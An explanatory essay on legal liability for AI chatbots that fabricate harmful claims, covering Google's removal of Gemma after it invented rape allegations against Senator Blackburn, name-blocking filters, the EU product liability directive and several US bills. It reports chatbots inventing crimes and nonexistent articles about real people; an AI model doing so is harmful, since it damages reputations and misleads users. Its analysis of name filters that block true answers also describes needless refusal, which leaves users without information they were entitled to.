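Google responded to complaints from Senator Marsha Blackburn by removing Gemma, a model that developers can download and build into their own products, from AI Studio. At a Senate hearing in autumn 2025, she criticised Google because Gemma had invented news articles linking her and Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. She then found that when asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma made up an accusation and linked to articles that did not exist. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Accuses Model*, the story involved a fictitious state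 trooper.

Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and by 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try the model. Her office's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025) presents the removal as a result of her letter. Google said it removed Gemma because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions, which it was not intended to answer. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

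The model itself had not changed. A developer who had put Gemma into a product could have kept serving the same accusation to the public, and Google could not recall the copies people had downloaded. Those copies would not have included any notice that Google had displayed in AI Studio. When people can download a model, filters and warnings on the company's website do little for the victim, so the developer has to deal with fabrication before releasing the model.

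In her second letter, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn reports that Google had called the falsehoods hallucinations that are unavoidable in all language models. She replied that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent any allegation when asked the same question, which in her view proved that the harm resulted from Google's choices.

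Gemini's answer supports Blackburn's point, because it shows that Google could build a system that handled this question correctly, which makes it hard to call Gemma's error inherent to the technology. But it does not prove that Google could have fixed Gemma at a reasonable cost. Gemma models are small enough to run on a single computer, store fewer facts, and have no search engine unless a developer adds one. One good answer also doesn't show that Gemini rarely makes things up about other people, and Google might have just blocked the question in Gemini. Blackburn's proposal that Google shut its models down until it can control them would also take away all their correct answers.

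| Complaint | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, ChatGPT | OpenAI filtered out statements about him | Blocked answer |
| Robby Starbuck, Meta AI | A settlement and an adviser's role | None by itself, though Meta said accuracy had improved |
| Marsha Blackburn, Gemma | Google removed the model from AI Studio | Change of access |
| Two publishers in Munich, AI Overviews | The overview told readers not to confuse the firms | Better answer, though the cause is unclear |

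Disclaimers cannot weaken political pressure or publicity, but these are available mainly to people who are already well known. Blackburn never sued. As a senator, she could question Google's staff in public and vote on the laws that govern it. Hood and Starbuck could attract publicity too, while the doctor in Aachen had to go to court.

### Why blocking a name does not make a model more reliable

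A filter that makes a model decline whenever a listed name comes up blocks correct answers as well as false ones. This can look like progress because factual reliability includes declining to answer, but a reliable model declines when it lacks the information.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 10,000 people and falsely accuses 100 of them of a crime. Ten of the 100 find out and complain, and the developer blocks their names. The chatbot now accuses 90 people instead of 100, which helps those ten, but it also stops giving true answers about them and anyone who shares their names, like the pupil called David Mayer. If users then ask about another 10,000 people, the chatbot will falsely accuse about 100 of them, because each person's chance of being accused is still 1%.

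Suppose instead that the developer trains the chatbot to look for a source before it accuses anyone, and that this prevents half of the false accusations. The number falls from 100 to 50 in each group, but most of the people this helps will never know they were at risk, so they will never complain. A developer that responds only to complaints would choose the filter, because blocking ten names saves the cost of ten claims, while the training would probably have prevented only about five of them. Yet in the first group alone, the training prevents five times as many false accusations as the filter.

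## Laws and proposals on the legal effect of disclaimers

A developer has little reason to choose the training over the filter unless the law rewards it for preventing falsehoods that nobody has complained about. Judges and legislators could create that reward by changing how much legal protection a disclaimer gives. They could take a middle position between accepting a general warning as a complete defence and ignoring it. A court would then give weight only to specific warnings, expect the developer to respond once it has notice of a falsehood, and treat any disclaimer as one part of reasonable care.

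Parts of this view already exist in the law. The American safe harbour for company forecasts requires specific warnings, and the court in Hangzhou looked at the provider's technical measures as well as its notices. The Georgia court took a similar approach to negligence, but its finding on defamatory meaning did not depend on OpenAI's care. Adopting the middle view would therefore require changing that part of the law too, so that a general notice alone could not establish that no reasonable reader would believe an accusation.

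Ignoring warnings altogether would be simpler, but it would remove a reason to write good ones.

The main argument for requiring a developer to respond after notice is that a complaint reduces the work involved. An employee has to check only one statement, often with help from the person who can most easily disprove it, instead of searching an enormous number of answers for the false one.

### One accusation under three rules

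In the earlier example, a chatbot falsely accused an accountant of embezzlement when a small-business owner asked about local firms. Suppose the accountant loses $40,000 of business before finding out and complaining, and will lose another $60,000 if the chatbot keeps repeating the accusation. Nine other people face the same losses that year. All ten complain, but only five can afford to sue, and the developer can't tell which five.

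The developer could have spent $150,000 to make the chatbot look for a source before accusing anyone, which would have stopped six of the ten accusations. Correcting an answer after a complaint costs almost nothing.

If the general warning is a full defence, the developer pays no damages as long as it keeps the warning on the page. It therefore does not build the source check and has no legal reason to answer the accountant's complaint.

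If the warning has no legal effect and the developer must pay for all the harm that a claimant proves, the developer corrects the answers, because each claimant could otherwise recover another $60,000. The developer still doesn't build the source check, because the check would cost more than the $120,000 saved by lowering expected payments from $200,000 to $80,000.

Now suppose the warning protects the developer only if it proves that it took reasonable care and corrected the answer promptly. Suppose too that the court regards the source check as reasonable care. A developer with the check then pays nothing for the four accusations the check misses. The check costs $150,000 and saves the developer the whole $200,000, so the developer builds it.

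| Effect of the general warning | Source check | Correction | False accusations | Harm | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | No | No | 10 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Irrelevant | No | Yes | 10 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Counts only with care and correction | Yes | Yes | 4 | $160,000 | $150,000 |

The middle rule does best here because some victims cannot sue. If at least seven of the ten could sue, the developer would build the check even if the warning were irrelevant. If only three could, it would not build the check under any of these rules. But under the middle rule, if the accountant is one of the four victims the check fails to protect, nobody compensates them for the $40,000.

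The result also depends on the court. If the judge accepted common industry practice as reasonable care, and no competitor had a source check, the developer would only have to correct answers after complaints. Under either of the stricter rules, the developer could also avoid claims more cheaply by stopping the chatbot from mentioning crimes by named people at all. The business owner would then get no warning about an accountant who really had embezzled money.

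### The European Union's product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), companies cannot use contractual disclaimers to avoid liability for certain harm from defective products. The directive defines software as a product and does not require claimants to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products already on the market stay under the previous directive, from 1985, so developers and claimants may argue over whether an updated chatbot is a new product.

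Under Article 15, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability towards an injured person. A cap like OpenAI's $100 would therefore not apply to a claim over a wrong drug dose.

Warnings have a little more effect. The European Union explains in a recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a directive) that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The test is how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the recital, a manufacturer may also have to foresee a user's lack of concentration, and people tend to read the disclaimer under a chat box without concentrating.

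However, courts must still consider a product's labelling when deciding whether it is defective, and article 13 lets them reduce damages if the injured person was also at fault. A developer could argue that a patient who ignored advice to check the answer was careless. As in America, an ignored warning might then reduce the damages the developer owes, making a safer design less profitable even though the warning defeats no claim.

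A bigger obstacle for the patient is another recital, under which an AI system is a product but information, such as the content of an e-book, is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar point under the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

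A developer could say the same about a wrong dose. The patient could reply, as in America, that the AI system composed the answer itself. The recitals give this some support, since they state that software can cause damage "through its execution" and that its designers should prevent hazardous behaviour. If that argument succeeds, the directive also makes the claim easier to prove, because a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

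The directive offers very little to people defamed by a chatbot. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not list damage to reputation, and a recital expressly excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of the listed kinds of damage. Only natural persons can claim, so companies like Wolf River and the Munich publishers could not use it. Somebody who became ill after a false accusation might have a claim, because personal injury includes medically recognised psychological damage and the victim need not be the user. For everyone else, the legal effect of a disclaimer still depends on national law.

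### Two bills in New York

In New York, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored a bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a blanket disclaimer. They also sponsored a bill that would prevent many companies from disclaiming liability for what their chatbots tell users.

The notice bill began with a 2024 incident in which, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *requiring notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), would have required operators to display a clear notice that output "may be inaccurate" or pay up to $1,000 per violation. Each user who did not get the notice would have counted as a separate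 violation, so omitting it for 100,000 users could have cost $100 million. The bill set no penalty for false output, even a fabricated crime, if the notice was properly displayed.

The first version of what became the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) was more demanding. It required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" of possible errors, which might have obliged a company to show that its warning still worked on people who had seen it for years. The final Assembly text left out that wording.

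The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. She called it "inflexible" and said it might violate free speech protections because it would have applied to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. ChatGPT already displays such a notice, so the bill would have made more difference to products like Grok, whose warning Campbell found only in the terms. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor in 2027.

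The veto probably did little harm to people in the sponsors' position. The notice would have been shown to whoever asked about them, and Meta could have cited it to argue that a reasonable reader would not believe the answer. The bill did not make the notice a defence, nor did it block other claims as federal law did for cigarette labels. Still, a company that displayed the state's required warning would have had a good argument that the warning was adequate.

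The other bill, the New York State Senate's *liability for false information provided by a chatbot* (2025), applies when a chatbot replaces a human representative or otherwise answers as a company's agent. The company could not disclaim liability for materially wrong information that costs a user money or does other demonstrable harm, even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. But the company would not be liable if it corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of notice.

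Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada closely resembles the situation this bill addresses. Under the bill, the airline would have owed him nothing more if it had corrected the chatbot and paid him the reduction within 30 days of his complaint. The bill would also make companies responsible for keeping their chatbots' answers consistent with their own policies, which Air Canada had failed to do.

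The 30-day rule rewards correction, as the middle view recommends, but requires little care before a complaint. A company could leave errors in place and compensate only the customers who noticed them. Apart from bodily harm, the bill covers only losses to the user, so it does not help the accountant. It also excludes developers that license their technology to the company running the chatbot, so any pressure on them would have to come from that company.

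Its wording also leaves unclear whether the ban on disclaiming liability would create a new liability for every wrong answer or only preserve claims that users already have. If it only preserves existing claims, a user might still have to prove negligence, and the company could still cite its warning as part of the care it took.

BillTrack50's *NY S05668* lists the bill as in committee since 7 January 2026, and no later vote has been reported. The legislature's two-year session ends with the year, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A narrower bill concerns chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that it would let people sue for actual damages and that operators could not escape liability by disclosing that the chatbot is not human. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that this bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on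 5 June 2026.

Gonzalez has had more success with legislation on companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Gonzalez (2025) announced in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* that the budget included provisions from her bills. These provisions address the risks of using chatbots for company, which have little to do with factual accuracy.

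### Two bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It covers careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Unlike the EU's definition of harm, the bill's includes financial and reputational injury.

The accountant could therefore sue over the chatbot's design, and would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as the source check, would have reduced the risk. A general warning would mainly help the developer defend against a claim of inadequate warnings. The developer might not need a warning even for that, because it would not have to warn adults about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. Developers might argue that everybody now knows chatbots make mistakes, but the business owner could have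 known that without knowing which answer was wrong.

The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, restrict where or how the user can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably include many arbitration clauses, like the one that kept Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft out of court. Public figures might gain less from the bill. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that they cannot avoid defamation's actual malice requirement by suing for emotional distress instead, and courts might treat product claims over damage to reputation the same way.

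Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make a developer immune from liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing how it trained and tested the product and how well the product performs. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

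In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill grants "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals must verify the output. The disclosures would be more useful than a blanket disclaimer, because a law firm could learn that one model often invents citations to state cases and choose another. But the developer would not have to fix the weakness it disclosed. If it documented that one citation in ten was false, it could keep its immunity unless someone proved recklessness, and only its customers would push it to do better.

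Developers would have to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. This would give them a reason to tell customers about problems they have found, but it may also discourage them from looking for more.

People other than the client could also lose their claims. The immunity covers errors that arise when a professional serves a client, but the text does not limit it to claims by that client. If a lawyer's research tool generated a false statement that an accountant had embezzled money, the developer could assert immunity even though the accountant had neither hired the lawyer nor seen the documentation.

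Neither bill is close to becoming law. The last action BillTrack50 lists for the AI LEAD Act is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* reports that Lummis's bill is with the Senate Commerce Committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers.

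| Law or bill | Effect on disclaimers | Claim by a falsely accused outsider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Terms cannot exclude liability, and warnings cannot make a defective product safe | Only for resulting illness or other listed damage | Adopted, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December |
| New York notice bill | Would have required a blanket disclaimer | None | Vetoed on 20 November |
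| New York liability bill | Would stop operators from disclaiming liability to users | Only for bodily harm | No vote reported |
| AI LEAD Act | Would void unreasonable limits on liability | Yes, for damage to reputation | No vote reported |
| RISE Act | Would grant immunity in return for detailed disclosure | Might be barred if a professional was using the product | No vote reported |

### Whether developers can give specific warnings

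A rule that credits only specific warnings may require models to flag uncertain statements more reliably than they can. A model can fabricate a crime without showing any sign of uncertainty, and the developer can't warn users about uncertainty that its system doesn't detect.

Some useful warnings don't depend on the model's confidence. Software can record whether a link opened, whether a search found a source, and when the training data ended. ChatGPT's warnings to Riehl in 2023 about the link and its training cutoff were correct. The harder problem is that a developer might attach "I could not verify this" to every answer to get the legal credit, which would turn a specific warning into a blanket one.

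A court could detect this by comparing error rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and marks 200 as doubtful. If 30 of the false answers are among those 200, then 15% of the marked answers are wrong but only 2.5% of the unmarked ones are, so users can use the marks to decide which answers to check. If the chatbot marks all 1,000, then 5% of the marked answers are wrong, the same as its overall error rate. The developer would need to test its marks and show the court the results, and the disclosures in Lummis's bill could include such figures.

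American defamation law also complicates giving developers legal credit for specific warnings. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has treated publishing despite serious doubts about the truth as reckless disregard. If a chatbot accuses someone of theft and adds that it is unsure, the claimant can cite the warning as evidence of something like doubt, even though no employee had any. If judges accepted that evidence, developers would be safer with a vague disclaimer under the chat box than with specific warnings. A rule that credits specific warnings would need some protection against their use as evidence of doubt, at least for developers that withhold serious accusations they cannot support.

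### The duty to correct

A duty to correct false statements helps people whom damages would not help. If the correction is prompt, later readers see the corrected statement, and a victim who cannot afford a lawyer can still send a complaint. The victim may also have evidence that no automatic check would find, such as a letter from the client whose money they supposedly stole.

But some people will complain about statements that are true. Suppose a developer receives 100 complaints, 30 of them from people who want to hide the truth, such as a doctor who did lose his licence. Investigating them all costs $50,000. Blocking all 100 names costs almost nothing, and nobody can sue for defamation over the removal of a true statement. A developer that cares only about cost will block them all, and patients will no longer learn from the model that the doctor lost his licence. American copyright law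 has had this problem since 1998. It protects online platforms that remove material after a complaint, and some people have used complaints to suppress lawful criticism.

Legislators could reduce the abuse by requiring complainants to identify the exact statement and supply some evidence, and by penalizing those who lie. They could also specify that blocking a person's name doesn't count as a correction when a true answer was available. Disputed accusations would remain difficult because a developer can't settle them as a court can. In those cases, the developer could reasonably satisfy the duty by having the chatbot name the source of the accusation and report that the person denies it.

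A developer may also try to correct a falsehood and fail, because a model can repeat it in different words. So a duty to make reasonable efforts is fairer than a duty to guarantee success. But a court would then have to decide how much effort was reasonable, which brings back the problem of the industry setting its own standard.

### Costs for small companies

Large developers can spread the cost of testing and handling complaints over more users. If meeting the rules costs $3 million a year, a company with 300 million users pays one cent per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays $30. A strict rule could therefore drive out small competitors, including some with more accurate products. Lummis's bill raises a similar problem because it would require a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers.

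The original text of the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), the companion to Gonzalez's liability bill, exempted operators with twenty or fewer employees, but the Senate text has no such exemption. Employee count is a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot can do, since a very small company can serve millions of people. An exemption would also leave people harmed by small operators' chatbots without a remedy.

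European Union law lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree by contract not to recover its losses from that company if the software is defective. This protects the small company, but an injured person can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which is usually better able to pay.
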